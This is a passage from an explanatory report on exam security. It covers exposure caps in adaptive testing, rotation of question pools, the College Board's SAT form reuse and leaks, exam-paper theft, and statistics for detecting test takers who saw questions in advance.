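chance of eligibility = cap × (times eligible / times shown), up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the cap is 0.20 and an item has been eligible for all of the first 1,000 test takers and shown to 500 of them. Its chance of eligibility becomes 0.20 × 1,000/500, or 0.40. If the item is still shown to half of the test takers for whom it is eligible, 20% of all test takers will see it. If a stronger group arrives and that share rises to 80%, the item's chance of eligibility will gradually fall towards 0.25.

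The agency does not have to simulate tests beforehand. It can remove a leaked item and let the other items' rates adjust, without taking the pool out of use to find new control values as the Sympson-Hetter method requires. It can also set lower caps for items that are easy to memorize or for test centres where theft is more likely.

This method is weakest at launch, when there are no counts yet. The computer treats every item as eligible, so the first test takers get the items it selects most often. Any items they steal would also stay useful longest. Simulating about 1,000 tests beforehand would give the counts a reasonable starting point. *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing* (van der Linden and Choi, 2020) improved the start-up and made the counts affect exposure sooner.

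### Two limits that apply to every cap

The exposure rates of all the items in a pool add up to the test length, L, so if no item's rate may exceed r_max, the pool must contain at least L/r_max items. A 30-item test needs a pool of at least 150 items under a cap of 0.20 and at least 300 under a cap of 0.10. A cap of 0.05 requires at least 600, so a pool of 500 cannot meet it, whatever method the agency uses.

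The same limit applies to each part of the test. If every test must include six geometry items, a cap of 0.20 requires at least 30 geometry items in the bank. With separate caps for ability bands, each band needs at least L/r_max suitable items.

A cap also limits overlap. In the overlap formula, (Σ rᵢ²) / L, each rᵢ² is at most r_max × rᵢ, so the sum is at most r_max × L, and therefore:

overlap ≤ r_max

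A cap of 0.20 guarantees an average overlap of no more than 20%, so guaranteeing Way's limit of 15% would take a cap of 0.15. The guarantee covers only the average, and individual pairs can overlap far more. In the simulation described earlier with a cap of 0.10, one pair of test takers shared 83% of their items.

### Items that nobody sees

An agency with 500 items could meet a cap of 0.20 by showing 150 of them to 20% of test-takers each and never using the other 350. Any two test-takers would then share 20% of their items on average, the highest overlap the cap allows, compared with 6% if the agency used the whole pool evenly. Twenty harvesters who remembered every item they saw would together know about 99% of the next test.

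The Sympson-Hetter method can come close to this outcome. When it withholds the best item, the test taker gets the next best, so items far down the ranking remain unused. Zhuang and colleagues also note that the method may do little for rarely used questions. The eligibility method has the same limitation because it acts only on items that would otherwise exceed the cap.

*A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model* (Leroux, Lopez and colleagues, 2013) found that Sympson-Hetter, random choice from a group of the best items, and no exposure control each used at most about 52% of the large bank. The progressive-restricted method used almost all of it, with the lowest overlap between tests and similar precision.

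The progressive-restricted method adds a random number to each item's information. The random number dominates at the start of the test and fades as the test goes on. Choosing items largely at random early on reduces precision only slightly, because little is known yet about which items will suit the person. The restricted part of the method bars any item that has reached its cap.

In Thompson's (2002) method, the computer first lists all the acceptable items and then favours the least used. Georgiadou and colleagues summarize a comparison of three methods in which only Thompson's used every item, and its measurement error was similar to that of the others. None of the three worked adequately for very weak or very strong test takers.

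Some unused items should stay unused because they are badly written or do not suit the test takers. Von Davier and colleagues count the items that appear less than 3% as often as they would if all items were used equally, so that staff can bring them into regular use or consider retiring them. For 30-item tests drawn from a pool of 500, that means an exposure rate below 0.0018.

### What exposure control costs in precision

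The loss of precision varies a great deal from one study to another. von Davier (2026), in *Stochastic Constrained Test Assembly for AI-Enabled Assessment Systems*, simulated ways of assembling fixed forms from a bank of 1,000 items. That study measures unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are used equally and approaches 1 when a few items get all the use. The table compares its results with those of two studies of adaptive tests:

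| Study | Items in bank | Test length | Exposure with weak or no control | Exposure with stronger control | Effect on measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Linden and Veldkamp | 753 | 50 | 38 items or passages over the cap of 0.25, averaging 0.70 | No rate above 0.25 by as much as 0.01 | Negligible change in error |
| *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* | 50 | 10 | Between 8 and 28 items ever used | All 50 items used | Error of 0.95 with either method |
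| von Davier | 1,000 | 40 | Gini coefficient of 0.88 | Gini coefficient of 0.59 | 27% less information |

A 27% loss of information makes the standard error of a score about 17% larger. To recover the lost precision with items of the same quality, the agency would need about 55 items instead of 40.

Van der Linden and Veldkamp had an easy case. Their pool of 753 items from the Law School Admission Test was well above the minimum of 200 needed for a 50-item test with a cap of 0.25. Only 38 items or passages had to be held back, and the pool evidently contained good substitutes for them. The simulated test takers were also spread evenly from weak to strong, so the test selected items of middling difficulty less often than it would for a real population.

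The second study used personality and attitude questionnaires, and the figures in the table come from one on time management. The study recorded whether each item appeared at least once in 100 simulated sessions at each ability level. Its results therefore show that random selection uses the whole bank, but not that it keeps every item's exposure rate low.

Limiting exposure could lose much more information in von Davier's simulated bank, where the most discriminating 12% of items had more than three times the peak information of a typical item. The methods that aimed for the most information used only about 120 items and left roughly 880 almost unused. They also exceeded the study's exposure ceiling of 0.30, since 40-item forms need at least 134 items to stay within it. Most of these methods penalized heavy use, which discourages overexposure but does not rule it out.

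A middle course, choosing items with probabilities proportional to their information, gave 54% more information than choosing them at random within each topic and difficulty band. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.18 to 0.42, still far below the 0.93 of the most selective methods.

The drawbacks of a cap depend mainly on how many nearly equivalent items the agency has. The cap does almost no harm if there are plenty of substitutes. An agency with a few excellent items and many ordinary ones has to accept less precise scores, lengthen the test or write more good items.

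### Selection rules learned from data

Some recent methods train the selection rule on past answers instead of deriving it from item response theory. Ghosh and Lan's *BOBCAT* (2021) learns to pick the questions that best predict how a student will answer the others. It favoured questions highly representative of the whole set, so different students shared many more questions than with existing methods. Ghosh and Lan called for constrained versions to be developed before the method was used in practice.

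Feng, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) built such a version in *Balancing Test Accuracy and Security in Computerized Adaptive Testing*. They added a reward for variety, weighted by λ, to the training goal. When λ is 0, the program aims only for accuracy, and when λ is very large, it chooses every question with equal probability. On data from a real adult proficiency exam with more than 90,000 students and about 1,700 questions, the program predicted students' answers better than a standard adaptive method with the same overlap.

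That standard method had no exposure control, so the result does not show that the new method beats Sympson-Hetter or eligibility control. The program could also choose only from questions that each student had answered, about 44 on average, and a fifth of those were held back to check its predictions. In a live test it could choose from the whole bank, which could produce very different exposure rates.

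Security still gets limited attention in this line of work. *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025) leaves explicit exposure control to future research. *CodeGENCAT* (2026), an adaptive test of programming, reports that two students share 25% of their first five questions on average and describes its method as meeting test security requirements. The 25% overlap was the lowest among the methods compared, but it is well above Way's 15%. The paper also reports that half of the questions are shown to at most 12.8% of students, but this figure doesn't measure how often the most exposed questions are shown.

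Duolingo tried randomized selection on real people in *BanditCAT and AutoIRT* (Sharpnack, Hao and colleagues, 2024), adding random noise to each item's discrimination before the computer chose the best item. In practice tests with 18 real-or-fake words drawn from a bank of 3,290, the most exposed word made up between 0.56% and 0.74% of all words shown, so 10% to 13% of test takers saw it. Scores were less consistent when people retook this test than with the older version, but the older version used 72 words, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the noise or the shorter test was responsible.

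The 2024 study counts exposure as a share of all the questions shown, so the maximum of about 1.2% in the company's 2026 simulation may have been misread earlier as a share of test takers. If it is also a share of questions shown, the most exposed questions reached between 10% and 22% of test takers. The maximum bank size of 595 would then be a number of questions, which fits the 585 missing-word questions in the 2024 practice test. The chance that at least one of twenty harvesters sees the most exposed question would be almost 90% or higher, instead of one in five.

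### A cap of 0.20 with 100,000 test takers

If 100,000 people take a test with a cap of 0.20, as many as 20,000 of them can see the same item. Lowering the cap helps only up to a point, because the total number of viewings stays the same. If each person sees 30 items, there are 3 million viewings, and a pool of 500 items averages 6,000 viewings per item however evenly the agency uses them. To keep every item below 1,000 viewings, the agency would need more than 3,000 items.

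How much this matters depends on how items leak. The chance that a crew of 20 harvesters sees an item depends on its exposure rate, and is the same whether 1,000 or 100,000 other people take the test. But any test taker might also post an item online. Suppose that each person who sees an item has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of posting it. The chance that somebody posts it is then 86% after 20,000 viewings and 1% after 100, the number of viewings in the small licensing exam mentioned earlier.

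A cap on the exposure rate limits how much two tests have in common, but not how many people have seen an item. To limit that number, an agency has to use a larger pool, give fewer tests from it, or replace items after a set number of viewings, as van der Linden and Veldkamp suggested.

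## Rotating questions across dates, regions and pools

An exposure cap slows harvesters, but they can keep collecting from the same items while a pool is live. Agencies therefore also change which items are live. Rotation means taking a pool or form out of use and bringing in another, either on a schedule or from one region to the next. A rest period is the time a pool or form then spends unused. A reserve form is a finished form that the agency holds back in case the planned one leaks. Single use means giving a form on one date and never using it for scores again.

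*Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* contrasts fixed tests, whose items are designed for a single testing event, with adaptive tests, which reuse the whole bank over time. A bank of 1,500 items could supply 50 fixed forms of 30 items with no shared items. If each form were used only once, a programme with six test dates a year would run out in about eight years, but one that tests every day would run out in less than two months. Some agencies reuse fixed forms too, which has gone badly for the SAT.

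### Building equivalent pools

Rotation is fair only if it makes no difference which pool a person gets. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Comparability of Scores and Passing Decisions*, notes that many adaptive tests rotate several pools for security, and argues that both scores and pass-or-fail decisions should be comparable across them. Two pools can give the same average score but differ in how reliable their pass-or-fail decisions are. If one pool has fewer items that distinguish well between candidates near the pass mark, its scores are less precise there, and more borderline candidates pass or fail by chance.

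To split 1,500 items into three pools, an agency would start with the content. If the bank has 300 geometry items, each pool gets 100. Software distributes these so that each pool has a similar mix of difficulty and discrimination. To check whether the pools are equally hard, the software adds up the probability of a correct answer over all the items in each pool, at each level of ability, and compares the resulting curves. It does the same with the items' information to check whether the pools measure equally well. The College Board requires the software that assembles versions of the digital SAT to match both curves and to meet content rules and exposure limits.

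Assembly software can also limit how many items two forms share. In *Controlling Test Overlap Rate in Automated Assembly of Multiple Equivalent Test Forms*, Lin suggests that controlling exposure and overlap together might protect security with little loss of quality, but says this needs more research. For an adaptive test, the agency has to match the pools as a whole and also simulate tests from every pool and compare the errors in the scores, because the computer may use only part of each pool.

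If an agency has already put all its items on one scale, the pools don't need any items in common. Shared items carry a leak from one pool to the next. If harvesters have collected 71% of a 500-item pool, and 50 of its items also appear in the next pool, they already know about 7% of each test from the new pool on its first day.

Test length and the exposure cap also limit how many pools a bank can supply. With 30-item tests and a cap of 0.20, each pool needs at least 150 items, so a bank of 1,500 can supply at most ten separate pools. Using more pools lets each one rest longer, but makes it easier to copy all of a pool's items while it is in use.

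### One large pool or three small ones

Suppose an agency has 1,500 equally good items, uses them evenly and gives 30 to each person. In each period, 20 harvesters take the test and remember everything they see. If all 1,500 items are in one pool, each has an exposure rate of 0.02. After one period the harvesters know 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, of the next person's test. After two periods they know 55%, and after three they know 70%.

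Now suppose the agency divides the items into three separate pools of 500 and uses one per period. Each pool works like the evenly used 500-item pool described earlier, so the harvesters know 71% of a test from the live pool by the end of its period. They know nothing about the next pool when it opens. But when the first pool returns in the fourth period, they know 71% of each test from the first day.

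Which arrangement is safer depends on how quickly stolen items reach buyers. The table gives the average share of a test that a buyer would already know, assuming that every buyer has the full list of stolen items:

| How the items leak | Periods 1–3, one pool | Periods 1–3, three pools | Periods 4–6, one pool | Periods 4–6, three pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 harvesters test on the first day of each period and pass items on at once | 53% | 71% | 86% | 92% |
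| The harvesters test steadily through each period and pass items on at once | 42% | 43% | 83% | 83% |
| The items reach buyers only after the period ends | 30% | 0% | 79% | 71% |

Rotation makes theft more damaging if thieves steal items early and sell them quickly, because each thief sees a larger share of a smaller pool. If thieves take the test at a steady rate, rotation makes almost no difference on average. It helps when stolen items reach buyers too late to be used, but most of that benefit is lost once the old pools return.

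Using all three pools at once and assigning each person one at random doesn't help against these harvesters either. A harvester has a one in three chance of getting a particular pool and then a 6% chance of seeing a particular item in it, so the overall chance is 2%, the same as with one pool of 1,500 items. Buyers again know 33% of a test on average after one period. ETS assured New York senators in 1994 that it used many GRE pools at once, but the number of pools mattered less than the total number of different items in them.

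Some agencies rotate pools quickly to stay ahead of slow leaks. Liu and colleagues analysed data from a large adaptive test that changed its pool every 10 days. If an item is stolen on the first day and the leak follows their model with a speed λ of 0.1 per day, an average of 37% of test takers know the item over a 10-day period, compared with 83% over a 60-day period. But the item keeps spreading while its pool is out of use. If the pool returns on day 60, almost every test taker who wants the item can have it.

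Cheats may also adapt to the schedule. In the same data, some items became much easier for a while and then returned to their earlier difficulty. Liu and colleagues conjecture that people who cheat may wait until early test takers have leaked some of a new pool, then rush to take the test before the agency changes it again. The shifts in difficulty could also be due to chance. An agency could make such timing harder by varying how long it uses each pool and not announcing the changes.

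### How the SAT reused its forms

The College Board rotated whole SAT forms between dates and countries. It typically gave a form in the United States first and later reused all or part of it overseas. Reuters reported on this practice, drawing partly on a confidential presentation that College Board staff prepared in June 2013. A month earlier, the organization had cancelled the SAT throughout South Korea because test-preparation companies had obtained the test in advance.

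According to the presentation, nine of the 18 forms in the College Board's worldwide stock had "some level of known compromise". Five of the nine were due for use outside the United States in the coming school year. The separate subject tests were compromised at a higher rate. Eight of the ten forms of the harder mathematics test had leaked in whole or in part, as had ten of the 13 biology forms.

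The College Board later confirmed that it had reused material from at least some of the nine forms, but said it had done so only in countries where it had not found the questions circulating. This regional rotation has a weakness, listed in the presentation as "mobility risk". Many Asian students travel abroad to take the SAT. A student from South Korea could fly to Japan and take a form that had already leaked at home, and scans and answer lists are even easier to move between countries.

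Chinese test-preparation schools built archives of old questions and turned them into booklets called *jijing*, which listed key words from the correct answers. One student who took the SAT in Hong Kong in December 2013 said such a booklet had given him the answers to about half of the critical reading section. He got a perfect 800. The Shanghai school that supplied it taught about 8,000 students a year, and its manager said students would think a school without a booklet wasn't teaching them properly.

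Reuters found eight occasions from late 2013 on when test material had circulated online before an overseas sitting, in addition to the incidents the College Board had announced. Several cases of reuse are known in enough detail to give dates. Three come from a second Reuters article, published by NDTV as *How Asian Test Prep Companies Exposed the New SAT*, and the reuse of the June 2014 test comes from the first. The 2017 case comes from THE Journal's *College Board Tightens SAT Security But Continues Using Old U.S. Tests Overseas*, and the one from 2018 from Gewertz (2018), in *Was the SAT Leaked?*

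| First given | Material given again | Approximate gap | What had leaked or been noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | January 2014, China | 13 months | A Shanghai school had used the earlier test for practice |
| June 2014, United States | January 2016, United States | 19 months | Students recognized several reading passages |
| March 2015, United States | October 2015, China and elsewhere | 7 months | A Chinese website posted passages two weeks before the test |
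| December 2015, United States | January 2016, parts of Asia | 1 month | Photographs and an answer list were in circulation |
| June 2016, United States | January 2017, Asia | 7 months | Sellers had supplied the test to students in South Korea |
| Autumn 2017, Asia | August 2018, United States (alleged) | 10 months | Questions and answers had reportedly been online for weeks |

The rest periods ranged from about one month to 19 months, and none was long enough. Someone who took a test a year ago has forgotten most of it, but a rest period doesn't protect questions that students have written down in a shared archive, which gets more complete as they add to it. After the December 2015 test, somebody posted a 21-page file of remembered questions on Reddit, with a discussion of the right answers.

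Reusing forms in an unpredictable order gives some protection, because students have to study many old tests to be ready for one. But with 18 forms, nine of them compromised, a diligent student at a school with a good archive could work through all nine. And once a seller knows which form is coming, buyers need to study only that one, however many are in the archive.

These cases came to light because something leaked or students compared notes, so they don't show how often the College Board reused a form without trouble. The head of ETS's test-security office said that "far less than 1 per cent" of SAT takers cheat, but Stacy Caldwell, the College Board vice-president in charge of the SAT, said she didn't think the College Board had specific statistics on how many had seen test material beforehand. Without such statistics, the ETS figure is hard to believe, particularly for East Asia, where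 nine students at one international school in Shanghai admitted having seen the entire January 2014 test in advance.

### When to replace a form, cancel or go ahead

In a letter to Reuters on 29 February 2016, the College Board (2016) explained how it responded to leaks. If it learned of a leak early enough, it replaced the form in the affected areas. If test day was close and only a few people seemed to have the material, it might go ahead and check the results for cheating afterwards. If the leak had spread more widely, it cancelled the sitting and offered another date. If it learned of a theft only after the test, it might do anything from analysing the results statistically to cancelling large numbers of scores.

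These rules are sensible, but they require a reserve form and enough time to deliver it. In late 2013, the College Board and ETS checked whether they had enough SAT forms to last until the redesigned test arrived in 2016. They counted the existing forms, brought back some set aside as spares for a related test, and built one more from unused items. They concluded that they had enough, including backups, after weighing the risk that several leaks would affect the same international test date. According to the letter, multiple leaks on one date had never happened in the organization's 100-year history.

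But when test forms leaked, the College Board couldn't get replacements to the test centres in time. It cancelled the South Korean sitting in May 2013 because many people seemed to have the material. In January 2016 it cancelled the test in mainland China and Macau after ETS confirmed that the form was for sale. Hong Kong, which was using a different form, went ahead. Delivering tests by computer has a practical advantage here, since a printed reserve form is of little use if a leak surfaces three days before the test.

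The October 2015 sitting in China is harder to defend. The College Board wrote that the tip it received lacked enough specific facts to be credible, and that it had "no evidence that any form had been stolen". It also said ETS distrusted the informant, who had previously stolen test material and seemed to be fishing for information. According to Reuters, the informant had told ETS in September that the March 2015 American test was circulating in Asia, and had sent ETS a text file, screenshots and photographs. The College Board was about to reuse that test, and a Chinese website with an estimated 500,000 monthly visitors had posted several passages from the test on 18 September.

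Both accounts can be true. The College Board was asking whether anyone had stolen the booklets for October or knew which form was coming. For a reused form, it also needed to ask whether the content had leaked at any time since March. ETS could have answered that by comparing the informant's photographs with the form it was about to send. Distrust of the informant was no reason to skip this check, because it didn't depend on anyone's honesty.

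After the 2013 leaks, the College Board also cut the number of test dates in South Korea, Egypt and Saudi Arabia from six a year to four, which meant fewer forms to protect and fewer chances to steal one. It kept all six dates in China, although the presentation attributed four compromised forms to a Chinese website. Caldwell said there had been no evidence of stolen test materials in China. Reuters calculated that cutting the dates there would have cost the College Board $1.2 million to $1.5 million in revenue over the next year, a little more than the reported cost of developing one new form.

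### The redesigned SAT

The 2016 redesign of the SAT made the old booklets obsolete. The College Board moved registrants it considered a security risk from the new test's first US date, 5 March, to 7 May, when it already planned to publish the form after the test. Because the May form would not be reused, anyone who came to copy questions would get only material that was about to become public, and the College Board could keep its limited stock of secret forms for ordinary students.

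The March questions did not stay secret for long. One Chinese company said it had sent 11 teachers to the United States, where they questioned 40 of its students leaving the test. Other companies read American students' discussions online. Within weeks, Reuters had seen two documents containing entire sections of the new test, and three students who had taken it confirmed that the material matched. The College Board said it would keep reusing questions.

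The problem therefore returned in January 2017, when parts of the June 2016 American test reappeared in Asia. Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of scans and photographs of the leaked form. THE Journal reported that the College Board cancelled some scores and cut overseas test dates from six a year to four. Its president, David Coleman, had said in September 2016 that the College Board would scale back reuse, but it declined to say whether it would stop reusing American tests overseas.

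In August 2018, American students reported that the College Board had given them a test it had already used in Asia the previous autumn. One tutor said that a client had easily found the Asian test online and that 20 others recognized it as the one they had just taken. The father of a Florida student sued the College Board and ETS, arguing that the reuse had put his daughter at a disadvantage. Gewertz reported that the College Board declined to answer questions about its test forms and had not acknowledged reusing them, though it had told Reuters in 2016 that it would continue reusing them. The students' reports make reuse likely, but they are anecdotal.

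### The digital SAT

Software now assembles many versions of the digital SAT from a secret pool, instead of a single form for everyone. The College Board says that no two students get exactly the same items. Students who retake the test get items they have not seen before. The College Board argues that this removes the risk of someone gaining an advantage from a form obtained in advance.

The argument holds for complete forms, but thieves can still collect individual items. Two versions count as different even if only one question differs, so students' protection depends on the overlap between versions and the size of the pool. Each digital SAT has 90 scored items. If the College Board used its items evenly and 20 harvesters photographed every scored question, it would need a pool of about 17,000 items to keep the known share of the next test below 10%. With 200 harvesters, it would need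 about 170,000. Near-identical items from the same template make this harder, because a student who has practised one will probably find the others easier.

Questions from the digital test appear to be on sale. According to a New York Times report of 28 January 2026, quoted in *Students Are Finding New Ways to Cheat on the SAT* (Currier, 2026), apparent copies of recent questions had been posted on social media and on websites based mainly in China. Sellers also offered questions on Telegram, and students passed them around in shared documents. Many copies had disappeared from the document site Scribd, apparently at the College Board's request, but the College Board had been unable to stop a website called bluebook.plus.

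The report shows that people can get items out of the digital test, but not how much a buyer gains, which depends on how often the stolen items are reused. If the pool is large and changes often, a buyer may see none of them on their test. If the College Board brings back old pools, the archives will become valuable, as the paper booklets did.

Using each form only once would not stop every leak from a test room either, because students in different time zones take the same test at different hours. Tatler's *SAT and AP Exam Answers Sold Nationwide* (2026), an investigation by a school newspaper, found sellers offering material from the College Board's Advanced Placement exams, which can earn American students university credit. Some of it came from students on the East Coast and reached buyers farther west before their exams began. The newspaper confirmed that leaked questions from four exams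 exactly matched the real ones. An agency can prevent this by starting everyone at the same time, or by giving each time zone a different form.

Cheating software is a separate problem. On 30 April 2026 the College Board sued two people over a program that allegedly sent SAT questions to a chatbot during the test and displayed the answers on the student's screen. Such a program would work just as well on a new test, because the student doesn't need to have seen any item before.

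### Leaks that bypass the test room

Exposure caps and rest periods limit only leaks that start with test takers. An item that nobody has taken has an exposure rate of zero, but its writers, editors and database staff have seen it. By June 2013, three entirely new forms of SAT subject tests had leaked, two in mathematics and one in biology. The presentation that reported these leaks included no explanation for them.

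A larger leak followed in 2016. A person with access to upcoming versions of the redesigned SAT gave Reuters 21 reading passages, each with about a dozen questions, and about 160 mathematics problems, according to THE Journal's *Massive Breach Exposes Hundreds of Questions for Future SAT Exams*. That is roughly 400 questions, which matches the figure in Education Week's *Education News in Brief* (2016). One version of the March test had five reading passages, so the 21 stolen passages would have filled about four forms. At about $1 million a form, replacing all four could have cost around $4 million if the College Board couldn't reuse any of their other material.

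The College Board took the affected forms off its schedule. In October it said the tests it had given since the theft did not include the exposed questions (THE Journal, *College Board Says SATs Didn't Include Questions Exposed in Breach*, 2016). Reuters had no evidence that test-preparation companies had obtained them. The FBI searched the home of a former College Board employee in August 2016, but a search does not establish who took the material.

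The College Board had received warnings about this risk. The full Reuters report, reposted by Goddijn (2016) as *'Massive' breach exposes hundreds of questions for upcoming SAT exams*, says that in an October 2013 review, the consulting firm Gartner found the organization had not developed plans to protect the new test from leaks or theft. In June 2014 an employee who helped manage the item bank complained that too many colleagues had access to secure data. He wanted to restrict access, especially to the answer keys, and objected to another department keeping a second copy. A College Board spokeswoman later said the situations he described had never occurred and that Gartner had since found significant progress on security.

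To illustrate his argument, suppose that each person with access has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the bank in a given year. With 50 such people the chance of a leak is about 5%, and with 500 it is 39%. The risk rises with the number of people whatever the exact figure. The College Board introduced lock boxes to protect printed tests in transit, but a spokesman admitted in 2016 that they could not stop a leak from an earlier stage of development or distribution.

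Outsiders can also steal exams by hacking. In November 2026, exams from the Australian state of Victoria were allegedly on sale after a hack. If the allegation is true, using those questions less often would not have protected them. A reserve exam would help only if the state had kept it on a separate system the hackers could not reach.

The College Board also had an intrusion that month. On 2 December it said that attackers had reached the systems that students and professionals use to create accounts and apply for financial aid. Its preliminary assessment suggested they had used sophisticated AI tools. The College Board (2026) had found no evidence of improper access to its stored test scores and content, but it was still investigating. The SAT planned for 5 December was to go ahead.

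### Papers assembled at the last minute

NEET, India's entrance exam for medical colleges, also leaked in 2026. About two million people take the exam, which has 180 questions and is given on paper. If they all get the same printed paper, the organizers must finish it well in advance, and anyone who helps write, print, store or transport it may be able to copy it. Under proposals in India, the organizers would instead build a large item bank and assemble each paper from it shortly before the exam.

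The main advantage is that most of the time there is no finished exam paper to steal. Suppose a 180-question exam draws on a bank of 18,000 items. Someone who sells 1,000 items stolen at random would give buyers only about ten of the exam's questions. An item writer who contributed 100 items could expect one of them to appear, whereas a member of a small committee that sets the whole exam may know dozens of the questions.

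The bank itself then becomes a target for theft. An insider or hacker who copies all of it has every question on the next paper and on later ones. Buyers would still have to memorize the answers, and someone who memorized 900 would know, on average, 5% of the paper. A searchable file of all 18,000 items would help only a candidate who smuggled a device into the hall. A stolen bank is therefore less damaging to a single exam than a stolen paper, but the damage lasts longer because the organizers might have to replace 18,000 items instead of 180.

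Filling the bank would also take a lot of work. There is no time to try out a paper assembled at the last minute, so the organizers need to know beforehand how hard each item is. If they followed the digital SAT, with 1,000 people answering each trial item and eight trial items per person, testing 18,000 items would take 2.25 million people, which is more than the number of NEET candidates in a year. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of posting any given item they saw online, about 1,700 items would leak before they had counted towards anyone's score. Trying out only some of the items from each template, as the College Board does, would reduce this work.

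The finished paper still has to reach the candidates. Printing it at thousands of exam centres on the morning of the test would remove weeks of storage and transport, but a broken printer or network connection could delay the exam. The paper would also need protection in the hours between printing and the exam. In 2026, according to Tatler, one seller of Advanced Placement answers promised material three hours before the exams began on the East Coast. If NEET papers existed three hours before the exam, a similar seller would have time to distribute them.

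Last-minute assembly is a good defence against theft from printers, warehouses and delivery vans. It would do much less against someone with broad access to the bank, so India would also have to store the answer keys on a separate system and limit how many items any one person can open. A smaller first step would be to prepare several complete papers and choose one at random shortly before the exam. With five papers, a thief who stole one would have a one in five chance of having the right one, and the organizers would need only 900 questions. But they would have to keep all five papers equally secret, or a thief could steal the whole set.

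## Test takers who have seen the questions

A leaked item distorts a test taker's score only if they remember it and then get it on the test. Preknowledge is a test taker's knowledge of specific items before the test. Ordinary preparation, by contrast, carries over to new questions. Someone who has learned how to find the area of a circle can answer any item on the subject, and the test is supposed to reward that. Memorizing that the answer to a question about a round pond is C helps only with that item, and the test taker will get it wrong if the agency changes the size of the pond.

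Practice on retired items counts as ordinary preparation because the agency will not use them again. But students often can't tell which items an agency has retired. The Shanghai school practised on the December 2012 SAT, as schools everywhere do with past papers. That practice became preknowledge when the College Board gave the test again in China in January 2014.

People can also see an item twice by accident. Someone who retakes an adaptive test drawn from the evenly used 500-item pool described earlier will again see about two of the 30 items from their first attempt, or about four with the unevenly used pool. *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy*, which concerns exams for medical students, distinguishes overexposure from illicit access. Both can leave the same pattern in a person's answers, so statistics can suggest that someone knew an item, but not how they learned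 it.

Innocent exposure can make an item much easier. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) gave 471 people four short trick questions that circulate widely in psychology studies, along with four new ones. Of these people, 396 had already seen at least one of the old questions. The researchers used the new questions to put both groups on the same ability scale, then compared the difficulty of the old ones. Two were clearly easier for the exposed group, with difficulty falling from −0.51 to −1.63 on one and from −1.07 to −3.18 on the other. If both questions had a discrimination of 1 and nobody guessed, the chance that a person of average ability would answer correctly would rise from 62% to 84% on the first and from 74% to 96% on the second. These estimates are rough because only 75 people had seen none of the old questions.

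### What preknowledge adds to a score

Let p be the share of items a person would get right without help, and c the share they already know. (This c has nothing to do with the guessing parameter in item response theory.) If the person always gets the known items right, and these are no easier or harder than the rest, the expected score is:

c + (1 − c)p

A person who would normally get 60%, but already knows 30% of the items and answers all of those correctly, can expect 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 72%. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) also assumes that test takers always answer known items correctly, and that weak and strong test takers are equally likely to know them.

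A test taker who knows a share c of the items in advance, and would otherwise have scored p, gains c(1 − p), so weaker test takers gain more. With 30% of the items known, someone who would have scored 30% gains 21 percentage points, while someone who would have scored 90% gains only 3. For someone who would have scored 60%, one friend's memories of the uneven pool add about 6 points, and the combined memories of 20 perfect harvesters add about 32.

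In an adaptive test, each item the test taker has already seen pushes the ability estimate up, and the computer then gives harder items. If the test taker hasn't seen those, they will get more of them wrong and the estimate will fall back. This correction fails if the harder items have leaked too.

In *Detecting Examinees With Pre-knowledge in Experimental Data Using Conditional Scaling*, Toton and Maynes (2019) randomly assigned 93 students at the University of Virginia to three groups, all of which took a 25-item GRE mathematics test. One group went straight to the test. Another first spent up to 20 minutes studying 12 of the items, and the third studied the same 12 with the correct answers marked.

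| | No advance material | Questions only | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 30 | 30 |
| Average right, 12 disclosed items | 7.7 | 8.6 | 11.3 |
| Average right, 13 other items | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Seconds per disclosed item | 77 | 33 | 20 |
| Seconds per other item | 98 | 104 | 124 |

The students with the answers got 75% of the whole test right, compared with 58% for those who saw nothing. If they had got all 12 disclosed items right and matched the unprepared group on the rest, they would have scored 76%. The formula's assumption about known items is therefore close to the truth when people have an accurate key and have just studied it.

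Seeing the questions without the answers helped much less. The gain of 0.9 items has a standard error of about 0.7, so it could be due to chance. These students answered the disclosed items in less than half the usual time, presumably because they had already worked through them. On a test with a tight time limit, the time saved could be an advantage, but here neither group with advance material did significantly better on the undisclosed items.

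Preknowledge helps much less if it depends on an amateur's memory. Toton and Maynes describe a 2014 experiment by Tiemann and colleagues, in which 20 people took a test and then wrote down what they remembered. The ten who knew beforehand that they would be asked to recall the test accurately remembered only seven items and two answers between them. The other ten, oddly, did slightly better, with nine items and 11 answers. Students who studied the resulting cheat sheets scored no higher than students who had none.

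Organized sharing can raise scores far more. Around 2002, average GRE scores rose by 50 to 100 points, on sections scored from 200 to 800, in several countries where people were posting items online and many others were reading them. Those averages included test takers who had seen nothing, so the readers probably gained even more. This was not a randomized experiment, and other things may have changed too, but a few volunteers with no reason to try hard are a poor guide to the effect of an archive with thousands of motivated contributors.

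### Comparing suspect and secure questions

The most direct way to look for preknowledge in one person is to compare their results on two sets of items, those that may have leaked and those that almost certainly have not. Sinharay, in *Documentation for the ScoreDiff R Function*, describes software for three statistics of this kind. The simplest is the Wald or Z statistic:

Z = (θ₁ − θ₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

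Here θ₁ is the person's ability estimated from the suspect items alone, θ₂ is the estimate from the secure items, and SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors. An honest person should get roughly the same estimate from both sets, so Z should be near 0. If the statistical model is right and the sets are long enough, Z exceeds 3.09 for about one honest person in 1,000.

Suppose a test has 40 suspect and 60 secure items, all of average difficulty with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing. A test taker of average ability gets 30 of the 60 secure items right, which gives θ₂ = 0 with a standard error of 0.26. The same person has memorized 24 of the suspect items and gets half of the other 16 right, so they score 32 out of 40. That gives θ₁ = 1.39 with a standard error of 0.40, and a Z of 2.9. The person has gained 12 extra correct answers on a 100-item test, but their Z is just below the threshold.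 Because scores also depend on luck with the items people haven't memorized, the agency would catch a little under half of those who cheat this much.

For this calculation, the agency needs a list of suspect items, which might come from a file it has found online or from signs that particular items have become easier. It also needs enough secure items. The eight unscored trial items on the digital SAT would be too few, because the same person's Z would then be only 1.7, and about one honest person in 23 would have a higher Z.

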